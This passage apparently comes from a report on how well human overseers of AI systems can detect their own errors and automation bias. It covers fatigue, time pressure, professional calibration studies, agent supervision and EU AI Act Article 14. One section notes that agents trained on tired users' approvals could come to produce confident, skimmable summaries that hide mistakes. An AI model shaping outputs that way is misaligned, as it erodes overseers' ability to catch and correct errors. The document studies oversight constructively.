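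Sundelin and colleagues then checked whether people who scored above the median had also rated themselves above it, and likewise for those below. Ratings matched scores in this way 55% of the time without sleep and 59% with it. The probability of a true difference of 10 percentage points or more was below 1%. The small difference offers limited reassurance, because guessing would be right about half the time and even the rested group did only slightly better. Sundelin and colleagues acknowledge that neither group had much accuracy to lose. Because people gave only one rating per test, the results also cannot show whether they knew which of their answers were wrong.

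*The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation* (Boardman, Bei and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern after longer deprivation. Forty adults who stayed awake for 60 hours judged their reaction times accurately but thought their arithmetic was worse than it was, especially on harder problems. After two nights of recovery sleep, they overestimated how much their reaction times had improved. A caseworker recovering from several bad nights might therefore trust their alertness more than they should.

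*The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies and found little agreement about how sleep loss affects self-assessment. In the studies that found an effect, people underestimated themselves more on six tasks, overestimated themselves more on five and judged themselves more accurately on three. Two studies found that calibration did not worsen. Two others found that confidence followed accuracy less closely after sleep loss, at least in some sessions, and two more found that people became more confident in wrong answers. None of the studies controlled for both general confidence and skill at the task, so the review cannot establish whether sensitivity fell.

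Brain recordings gave more consistent results. An electrical signal typically appears within about a tenth of a second of an error, and a later one is associated with awareness of the mistake. Sleep loss weakened the first signal in six of ten studies and the second in five of nine. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a later review, also found a more consistent effect on the first signal than on the second. But a weaker signal does not prove that a person missed the error, and none of the studies Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues reviewed had people report their errors as they made them.

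Boardman's (2022) doctoral thesis found that people were less aware of their errors after restricted sleep, but not after a night without sleep. If this holds up, several short nights may endanger oversight more than one sleepless night, perhaps because people have less reason to suspect that their judgement is impaired. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* similarly found that young men recognised fewer pictures correctly and became more confident in their wrong answers over the course of the study. They also responded faster, so some of the change may have come from getting used to the test.

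Tired operators might compensate by relying more on advice. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked 96 students to estimate distances between European cities, then showed them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. Students who had been awake for 24 hours moved 43% of the way towards the advice on average, compared with 34% for rested students.

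| | Adviser's average error | Shift towards advice, rested | Shift towards advice, no sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good adviser | 16% | 47% | 53% |
| Mediocre adviser | 55% | 22% | 34% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the mediocre adviser. The sleepless students may have used the mediocre advice better than the rested ones did, even though this pattern looks like a failure to tell good advice from mediocre advice. Their own first estimates were off by 52% on average, so the mediocre adviser was about as accurate as they were. Averaging two equally accurate estimates usually improves on both if their errors are independent, and here that would mean moving 50% of the way towards the adviser's estimate. The sleepless students also gained more accuracy from the good adviser. The same habit would be harmful if the advice were consistently biased, as a benefit system's recommendations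 might be.

Long sessions can tire people even after a good night's sleep. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* describes a study by Maniscalco and colleagues (2017) in which people's performance on a long visual task and their metacognition tended, if anything, to change in opposite directions. The researchers argued that the two draw on a shared, limited resource, so using more of it for one leaves less for the other. A negative correlation alone does not prove this, because practice and boredom could also affect the two differently. Still, given this correlation, an agency cannot take a steady error rate late in the day as evidence that caseworkers' doubts are still informative.

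### Doing two things at once

Casework often requires people to keep one thing in mind while judging another. In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) had people make visual decisions and judge their confidence in them during a memory task. A heavy memory load harmed both the decisions and the confidence judgements. When people had to manipulate what they were remembering, only the confidence judgements suffered. A caseworker working out dates in their head could therefore read the employer's letter as well as usual but be less able to tell whether they had read it correctly.

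Other experiments give mixed results on how general this is. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports that adults' confidence became less accurate when they also had to think about other people's mental states, though any second task might have had the same effect. In *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*, however, a second task did not reduce metacognitive efficiency. Efficiency was fairly low in every condition, so it may again have had little room to fall.

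*Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. Conflicting information made people worse at the task and less confident, but did not reduce their overall meta-*d′*. Their efficiency score, which is meta-*d′* divided by *d′*, rose because *d′* fell. The paper warns against treating this rise as better self-monitoring. People's confidence fell appropriately with their performance, which is the least worrying way for an overseer to respond to pressure.

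Motivation might explain some of the disagreement. *Metacognition is mentally demanding* proposes that judging one's own thinking takes effort, and that people use mental shortcuts to avoid it unless they have a reason not to. Most laboratory studies give them no such reason. If the proposal is right, a busy caseworker may still be able to recognise their errors but may not make the effort.

### Working against the clock

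A caseworker who closes each file as soon as the evidence reaches a fixed level achieves a given accuracy in the least time. But every decision then rests on a similar amount of evidence, so the caseworker has little basis for being surer of some than of others. *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off* demonstrates this effect with a computer model and examines it in three experiments with 102 students. In the model, confidence was more accurate when decisions stopped at a random time or when the evidence required fell as time passed. A strict time limit per file could therefore lead to more mistakes than a general instruction to be quick, but leave the caseworker with a better idea of which decisions are mistaken, because time would run out on some files and not others.

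*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), by Rosbach and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

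*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, reports that people gave the AI's advice significantly more weight under time pressure. When the advice was wrong, their performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain. Across all cases, however, the AI reduced the harm from time pressure. The paper does not treat automation bias as the main bias, and notes that the results may depend on how the researchers simulated time pressure.

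Relying more on a usually helpful system when time is short can be sensible, and greater reliance does not show that the pathologists failed to notice what they were doing. Showing that would require confidence ratings with good and bad advice, with and without a time limit. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) comes closer to this. In three experiments, 1,372 people each solved about seven short reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty.

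People did much better when the AI's answers were accurate than when they were faulty. Shaw and Nave put the difference at 0.81 on a scale called Cohen's *h*, which would match, for example, 70% right with an accurate AI and 31% with a faulty one. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when they answered wrongly. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third paid people for each right answer and gave them feedback on each problem. Shaw and Nave report that the pattern persisted in both. An accurate AI offset some of the accuracy lost to time pressure and increased the benefit of the payments, but a faulty one lowered accuracy in all conditions.

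"Did not eliminate" allows for some reduction, and confidence can rise generally without a loss of sensitivity. People who trust an AI for good reasons will also be confident in its wrong answers. But that defence is weaker for Shaw and Nave's participants than for Marcoccia and colleagues', who never learned whether they were right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people could see during the task that the AI made mistakes, and a faulty AI still lowered their accuracy.

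### Money and accountability

In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, paying people made them only slightly more willing to say "I don't know", although higher stakes should give people a reason to examine their judgement more carefully. One study reviewed by Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues found a clearer benefit in sleep-deprived people. When they could earn money for doing well, their brains' first response to errors was as strong as when they were rested.

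Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Two sides of the same coin*, showed that financial incentives can improve people's confidence judgements in some ways while also biasing them. People made visual decisions and were more likely to gain money, or avoid losing it, if they reported their confidence accurately. Higher stakes improved some aspects of that accuracy, for both gains and losses. But the prospect of a gain also made people more confident, and the prospect of a loss made them less confident, regardless of how good their decisions were.

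Suppose the benefit agency pays a bonus for good decisions, while another agency fines caseworkers for bad ones. Caseworkers at both might assess their own judgement more carefully, but those at the first would tend to report more confidence in their decisions on the same files. If both agencies recheck every decision made with less than 75% confidence, the first will recheck fewer. Rechecking the 20 decisions each caseworker is least confident about would avoid this problem, because a uniform shift in confidence does not change how the decisions rank.

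Accountability can also direct people's attention to the wrong thing. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions. Students who had to answer for other things, such as their speed, did not benefit in the same way.

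Skitka and colleagues measured what people did, so the students may have checked the instruments more without getting any better at recognising when they were being misled. Accountability may have improved regulation but not monitoring. An agency that ranks its staff by files closed per day holds them accountable for speed, so it has no reason to expect this benefit. To expect it, the agency would have to review the quality of their decisions, and the staff would have to know about the review.

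### From the laboratory to a shift

Speaking in front of unfriendly judges in a laboratory resembles working while a disapproving superior watches, and a second task is something like an alarm that interrupts work on a file. But the stress tests lasted minutes, while the pressure of a quota lasts for months. A superior who expects approvals also pushes the caseworker to approve, whereas the judges did not push participants towards any particular answer. Most participants were young and healthy, and Sundelin and colleagues excluded people with sleep problems, who may be most at risk on a night shift.

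Experience could make real operators better at noticing their own fatigue. Sundelin and colleagues point out that most of their tests were new to the participants, whereas people who do the same job every day know how it feels when they are alert. They cite evidence that drivers' awareness of their own sleepiness and impairment predicts how badly they drive, and a study in which nurses on a night shift erred on the safe side by rating their reaction times as worse than they were. Tired people may still not act on such impressions. Reopening a file takes time, and the caseworker who most needs to do it may have the least time left.

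None of these studies measured how well the same operators could pick out their own errors both when rested and after a hard shift. A test taken when rested is therefore weak evidence of how well an operator will do this at the end of the day, even if the average effect of fatigue is small. Suppose an agency requires an AUC2 of 0.70, and its 200 caseworkers average 0.75 when rested, with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 168 of them meet the requirement. If fatigue lowers everyone's score by 0.05, the gap between neighbouring groups in the first study by Reyes and colleagues, only about 100 still meet it. Fatigue might instead harm some people and help others, with no effect on average, a pattern that Smith and colleagues' results do not rule out for stress. The number who meet the requirement may then change little, but they may not be the same caseworkers who passed when rested.

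An agency could measure the average effect of a shift on caseworkers' judgement by giving them files with known answers at the start of some shifts and at the end of others, and asking them to rate their confidence in each decision. The two sets of files would have to be equally difficult, and the agency would have to compare errors, average confidence and sensitivity separately. To certify a particular caseworker as fit to oversee the system when tired, the agency would still need hundreds of decisions that person made when tired.

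## Evidence from people at work

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who know how much they know. The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since 1965, so its forecasters put a number on their uncertainty every working day. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on American forecasting programmes and concluded that forecasters can give reliable (well-calibrated) probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures.

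Weather forecasters can learn the limits of their judgement more easily than caseworkers can. They give a numerical answer to the same question every day and know by the next day whether it rained. A caseworker's wrong refusal may never be discovered.

As with operator A, though, good calibration alone doesn't show that forecasters know which of their forecasts are weakest.

### Intelligence analysts

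Analysts who predict political events wait longer to find out whether they were right, and the outcomes are often less clear. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-point scale in the internal versions of their reports, such as one chance in ten that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two outside experts later judged whether each event had happened.

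The analysts put 94% of the events on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which splits in the same way as the scores of operators A and B:

0.240 + 0.016 − 0.182 = 0.074

The first figure reflects how uncertain the events were, and the other two are the calibration penalty and the credit for resolution. The penalty is small, corresponding to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Most of that gap came from caution. When Mandel and Barnes moved the 75% forecasts up to 90% and the 25% forecasts down to 10%, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, the gap shrank to less than 5 points. The analysts were most underconfident about hard questions and those that mattered most for policy. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from those that didn't, but they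 were just as underconfident.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, examined about 2,000 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because the questions were easy.

Unlike weather forecasters, the Canadian analysts had no systematic feedback on their accuracy, so such feedback cannot explain their success. Mandel and Barnes suggest accountability instead. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers in government, and they know that a mistake on an important question will have serious consequences. This fits the experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which students who had to answer for their accuracy checked an automated aid more carefully. However, Mandel and Barnes had no comparison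 group of analysts who were not accountable. They compare their results with an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts were overconfident, but those experts answered different questions.

A manager reviewed every forecast, and the analyst had usually consulted colleagues before writing it. The forecasts were therefore the work of several people, and their good calibration may reflect the review more than any one analyst's self-knowledge. Mandel and Barnes left about a fifth of the numerical forecasts out of the main analysis because their outcomes were too unclear, but the scores remained good when they added these forecasts back with partial values.

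Both professions routinely state probabilities about specific events. A benefit caseworker, by contrast, records only "approve" or "refuse", whether certain or close to guessing. If a refusal later proves wrong, nobody can check how sure the caseworker was, and the caseworker may not remember.

### Physicians

Physicians make difficult judgements all day but often get little feedback on them, because a patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis or take the problem to another doctor. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared physicians' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated patient or a supervisor's rating. Seven of the 20 comparisons showed a positive relationship between the self-ratings and the outside measure. In the other 13, the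 relationship was weak, absent or inverse.

In one of these studies, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they understood terms used in evidence-based medicine, then explained the terms to an interviewer who did not know the ratings. Their explanations rarely matched the ratings and never showed more understanding than they had claimed. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that these were professionals talking about their own field.

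The figure of 13 out of 20 may understate how well physicians know their own abilities. Some of the studies were small, and a study of 50 physicians would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.29, the average for self-ratings of ability in general, almost half the time. Physicians may therefore know about as much about their own abilities as other people do, which is not much. Davis and colleagues found no sign that the results varied with training or experience. In several of the studies, the least skilled and the most confident physicians assessed themselves least accurately, although regression to the mean alone would produce some of that pattern.

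Two of the results suggest that how well people judge their own ability depends on the kind of skill. Physicians who rated their own language skills and cultural competence highly had more satisfied patients, but those who thought themselves better at detecting patients' hidden emotions were worse at it. The reason may be that physicians can usually see when a patient doesn't understand a sentence, but get no such signal when a patient hides distress. Two small studies can't establish this.

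An overall self-rating does not show whether a physician notices that a particular case is too hard. Ashley Meyer and colleagues studied this by asking 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder, and to rate their confidence in each diagnosis, according to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013). The results, as Becker's Hospital Review gives them in *Study: Physician Confidence Not Linked to Diagnostic Accuracy*, were:

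| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 |

If a rating of 7.2 means 72%, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. They asked for more help with the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty. But the more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they asked for, and tests are one way to discover a mistake.

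The size of the overconfidence depends on which cases the researchers choose. Researchers who select cases that almost every physician gets wrong will find that physicians are overconfident, just as Marcoccia and colleagues' participants were overconfident about questions that the chatbot could not answer. Ordinary practice probably contains few cases this hard. The small change in confidence is more worrying. Accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases, but confidence was less than one point out of ten lower, so a colleague who saw only the confidence ratings would not have guessed that nearly all the harder cases had been misdiagnosed.

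### Passport officers

Passport officers who judge whether two photographs show the same person seldom find out if they were right. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their workplace, the Sydney Passport Office. Student volunteers came to each desk with a code that brought up either their own photograph or one of a similar-looking student. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the volunteer.

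Officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The test was easier than detecting real fraud in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from 17 people, whereas a criminal can look for a closer match.

In a second test, 27 officers compared pairs of photographs on a screen. They took longer than a group of 38 students but were not significantly more accurate overall. In a standard face-matching test, officers averaged 79%, about the same as the general public's 81%. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would score 50%. The officers averaged more than eight years in the job, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests.

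White and colleagues did not ask the officers how confident they were, so these errors are not direct evidence of poor self-knowledge. The errors do suggest that officers may not realise how hard the task is, because recognising familiar faces is easy and nobody tells them when they get an unfamiliar one wrong. Kramer's online volunteers had some insight into their face-matching decisions, and passport officers may too.

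The 14% error rate matters for remote biometric identification, where the AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match. If two officers' mistakes were unrelated, both would accept a false match only about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14). But some pairs of faces look alike to almost everyone. If a fifth of false matches are lookalikes that each officer accepts 70% of the time, and officers reject all the others, each officer still accepts 14% of false matches, but both accept the same one about 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7). The second officer then adds much less protection. Face recognition software searches for similar faces, so its false matches probably include many lookalikes. Employers also cannot assume that long-serving officers are competent at this task. Testing them on faces of known identity would be a better guide.

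### Software developers

Software developers get quicker feedback on some of their work, since a program often fails as soon as they run it, but they get much less feedback on whether a tool is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that investigated this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, they had a random 50% chance of being allowed to use AI.

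| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the measured effect is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but the developers' estimate is well outside it. Economists and machine learning experts had forecast even larger time savings, of 39% and 38%, so the developers were not unusually optimistic.

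No developer could have measured the effect reliably from their own work, because each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks took anything from minutes to hours. That difficulty alone would have led some to guess too high and others too low. But their average estimate was wrong by 39 percentage points and had moved only slightly from their forecast, which suggests that they relied on what they already believed about AI. They may also have noticed that the work felt easier and taken this as a sign that it was faster.

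These results are now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and in the second, AI shortened their tasks by an estimated 18%. For the 47 new participants, the estimate was 4%. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in task time, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

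The researchers think AI probably saved more time than the trial measured. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most.

Someone who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved them 20% of their time would have been badly wrong at the start of the year and may have been about right by the end. Their belief would have become more accurate because the tools improved, not because they became a better judge of their own work.

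Newer estimates are higher still. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Nobody measured their actual gains, so the survey can't show how wrong they were. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial or because they do different kinds of work. The researchers looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could examine the public output of two of these people and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

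METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people using two AI models to make a program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows how soon an accurate estimate of what AI contributes can go out of date, though the pilot had no group without AI and so could not measure the total time AI saved.

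Someone can misjudge how long a task took and still catch every error in it. But the developers' difficulty is similar to the caseworker's, since neither sees how the same work would have gone without the system.

### Approving what AI agents do

Many developers now supervise AI agents, which carry out a series of steps such as editing files and running commands. Data from real use suggest that developers often reject the agents' work. SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 sessions with coding agents up to early September 2026. In its analysis of users' messages to one agent, Claude Code, about 46% were corrections, rejections or reports of failure. Across the collection, 59% of the code that agents produced remained in the versions that developers saved to their projects.

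These figures don't show how well people oversee agents, because nobody knows how many faulty outputs the users should have rejected. A person can correct an agent often and still miss its most serious mistakes. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code rose from 18% in February to 53% by early September. An automated scanner found 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand added lines in this code as in code that people wrote themselves.

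People who let an agent write everything may be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects, so less careful review may not be the cause. But developers would be more likely to catch crashes than security flaws even if they reviewed everything with equal care, because a security flaw, unlike a crash, can stay hidden until someone looks for it or exploits it. How often they correct agents therefore mostly reflects the mistakes they can see.

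People can also review one part of an agent's work carefully and neglect another. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely. An agent can delete a file or send data over the internet without leaving a trace in the code. These users evidently knew about their habit, since they reported it themselves. Some may have had good reason to think the actions were harmless, and others may have known of a risk and approved them anyway.

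Supervising several agents leaves less attention for each. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Usage records cannot show whether these people noticed when they had lost track of what an agent was doing.

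### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. Agents produce plans, explanations and requests for approval faster than a person can examine them, so people start approving requests out of habit. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill they need to recognise a bad plan. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial automation in 1983. As a system does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

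Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could also affect the agents. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries would make later mistakes harder to notice.

Metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's correct judgements from one's mistaken ones, declines as skill declines. A caseworker who no longer works out entitlements from scratch could therefore become worse at spotting faulty recommendations and also less likely to feel unsure about the ones they miss. Ordinary work would not reveal the decline, because a caseworker who accepts an accurate system's recommendations gets good results however little they remember.

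The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a position and report no new data. Much of their evidence either concerns other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or consists of developers' accounts of their own boredom and inattention. To show that oversight itself erodes skill, researchers would have to test the same overseers without AI at intervals over months or years, and compare them with similar people who continued to do the work themselves.

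They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that with a search engine people evaluate a page, whereas with an agent they must authorise a chain of actions while it is still under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This gives reason to doubt that people will adapt unaided, but it does not show that they can't, since developers who reject much of what agents produce have evidently learned to distrust some of it.

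The remedies Mitchell and colleagues recommend include regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks and training people to notice their own lapses of attention. The training trials give little reason to rely on such training alone. Breaks and rotation look more dependable, because they work even when people don't notice that they are tired.

They also suggest watching for signs such as shorter reviews and fewer disagreements with the agent. These signs are ambiguous, since a reviewer who rarely objects may have become careless or may be supervising a better agent. An organisation can help tell these cases apart by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the agent's outputs. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff performance, and that staff could learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

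### Real work and known answers

In workplace studies, passport officers with years of service did no better than the public, and developers misjudged the effect of AI on projects they knew well. These findings answer a common objection to laboratory research, that volunteers make mistakes because they are inexperienced or don't care about the result.

But the closer a study is to ordinary work, the less its researchers usually know about who was right. White and colleagues knew which photographs were false because they had staged the fraud. Meyer and colleagues used written cases with established diagnoses. SALT-NLP recorded people doing their own work, but could identify faults in the code those people accepted only if a scanner could detect them.

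Measures of confidence are even rarer in these records. The passport study did not measure it, and the developers estimated time, not how likely their code was to be right. Mandel and Barnes had both probabilities and outcomes from real work, but a manager had already reviewed the probabilities. None of these studies shows how well individual professionals can pick out their own mistakes in their ordinary work.

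The occupations also differ in many ways besides feedback, including who chooses them and how hard the questions are, so comparing forecasters with physicians cannot prove that feedback is why forecasters are better calibrated. The training experiments make this explanation more credible because feedback improved calibration in them, often after a single round.

### How much feedback overseers get

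Some oversight jobs resemble weather forecasting because the outcome is soon known. Someone who supervises a system that predicts the next day's electricity demand can see the actual figure a day later. If they write down how much they trust each prediction, they can check whether their trust was justified.

A decision about a person usually affects what the overseer can learn about whether it was right. A recruiter who accepts an AI system's advice to reject a candidate never sees how that candidate would have done the job. A benefit caseworker hears about some wrong refusals through appeals, but is less likely to hear about wrong approvals, because applicants who receive money they aren't entitled to have little reason to report it.

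Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 recommendations to refuse, 50 of which are wrong. The caseworker overrules five of the wrong ones and accepts the other 45. If one in nine of the wrongly refused applicants appeals and wins, the caseworker learns of five mistakes, perhaps months later. The caseworker's error rate then appears to be 0.5%, when it is really 4.5%. This feedback is true but incomplete, and a caseworker who trusted it would become more confident and less accurate about their own judgement.

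Appeals may also reveal an unrepresentative sample of mistakes. Applicants who understand the rules or have a lawyer are more likely to challenge a refusal, so the caseworker may learn to be careful with their files but remain confident about other applicants' files.

Rare errors would make learning slow even if the caseworker heard about all of them. Someone who expects to be wrong in 1% of files but is actually wrong in 3% has about a one-in-five chance of making no more than one mistake in the next 100 files, which would be consistent with their belief. Learning which kinds of file they tend to get wrong takes even longer, because three or so mistakes are too few to reveal a pattern.

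An agency could give caseworkers better feedback by asking them to record their confidence in each decision and having a colleague decide a random sample of the files again. It would then tell the caseworkers about any disagreements within days. A random sample would include wrongly granted applications and refusals that nobody appealed. The colleague would not always be right, so a third person would have to settle the disagreements. Going by the training experiments, caseworkers might learn how often they are wrong without learning to tell which of their decisions are wrong.

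The agency could also follow the Canadian analysts by having a colleague question the caseworker's reasoning before a decision takes effect. This would help applicants even if the caseworker never became more self-aware, but it would take staff time on every file it covered. In either arrangement, the colleague should reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, because it could otherwise mislead them both.

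## Whether regulation can presume a baseline, and how some regimes test for it

An agency is more likely to arrange feedback, second opinions and training if the law requires them. What the law requires depends on what lawmakers meant when they wrote that overseers should "remain aware" of over-reliance. They may have been predicting that overseers would monitor themselves well enough, or requiring somebody to make sure that they do. Or they may only have been deciding who is responsible for a mistake, even one that nobody could have noticed.

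Evidence about human ability affects these three readings differently. If caseworkers are poor at noticing when a recommendation sways them, the prediction is false and the duty is hard to fulfil. A rule about blame would still work as written but would start to look unfair.

### What the wording supports

Article 14 of the AI Act seems mostly to impose a duty, because its fourth paragraph, as given on the European Commission's page, requires only that overseers "are enabled" to stay aware of automation bias.

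The duty still rests on a prediction that overseers will catch errors. Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite" the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Suppose the benefit system wrongly recommends refusal in 5 files out of 100 and the provider cannot improve it. Lawmakers can accept such a system partly because a caseworker will review each file. If caseworkers catch only one of the five errors, four applicants are wrongly refused benefits, even if the provider and the agency have done everything the Act requires.

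Lawmakers did not rely on this prediction everywhere. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays in that class even if a person reviews all its output. If lawmakers had been sure that human review makes a system safe, they could have exempted every system that has it.

Laux and Ruschemeier find the prediction again in Article 6(3), which exempts some tools that only support a human decision. Providers assess for themselves before launch whether the exemption applies. A tool designed only as support can still sway its user, and it is unclear how anyone would prove that it had not. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers who claim the exemption should have to address automation bias in their self-assessment.

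The wording of Article 14 gives little support to the idea that it is only about blame. The Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, not on the employee at the screen. In practice, though, the caseworker's name may be the only one on a wrongful refusal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this danger in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator protects the system by taking the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

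### The defence of the awareness duty

A law can reasonably stop at enabling awareness. A provider may sell the same system to a hundred agencies and cannot know who will use it, how tired they will be or how many files they will have. The agencies do know, so Article 26 leaves competence to them. The Act also covers uses as different as matching faces and awarding benefits, so a single required course or test would fit most of them badly. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the wording may be cautious because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias in these settings and what reduces it.

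They also suggest why lawmakers named only this bias. Lawmakers may tolerate human mistakes that do not shift decisions from people to machines. On that view, a caseworker who wrongly overrules a good recommendation has still made the decision themselves.

The defence is weakest on who controls the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability, workload, the difficulty of the task, the social environment and the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 places the awareness duty on providers alone. A provider could therefore design an excellent warning that caseworkers may have too little time to act on, because their agency gives them three minutes per file.

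Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that if awareness of automation bias is important enough to be named in Article 14, the "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) should include it, and deployers should have to enable that awareness as far as they control the causes of the bias. They call this reading possible and plausible, so an agency cannot be sure that a court would adopt it.

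### How much would satisfy the duty

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to do more than notify people that automation bias exists. A paragraph in the manual would notify them, but the warnings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested did not reduce a biased assistant's influence. Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and in Laux and Ruschemeier's view that word means nothing unless someone assesses whether the awareness measures worked.

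They go further and suggest that if automation bias occurs, this could itself be evidence of a breach. That would be a very strict standard. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, so a court that applied this standard might find almost every provider in breach. A more workable standard would be whether the provider tested its measures on people like the intended overseers and found that they accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

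A strict standard could also lead to too many warnings, because a provider that is liable for over-reliance but not for excessive doubt has a reason to attach one to every recommendation. This would harm the agency and the applicants when caseworkers overruled sound advice.

Proving a breach would be hard in any case. One wrongful refusal is weak evidence, because the caseworker might have misread the employer's letter without any influence from the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, and that re-enacting an agency's work as an experiment would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the records, including what the agency told its overseers and how long each decision took. If a caseworker approved 50 refusals in ten minutes, the time stamps would show that the caseworker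 had not read the files, but not whether the caseworker knew they were deferring to the system.

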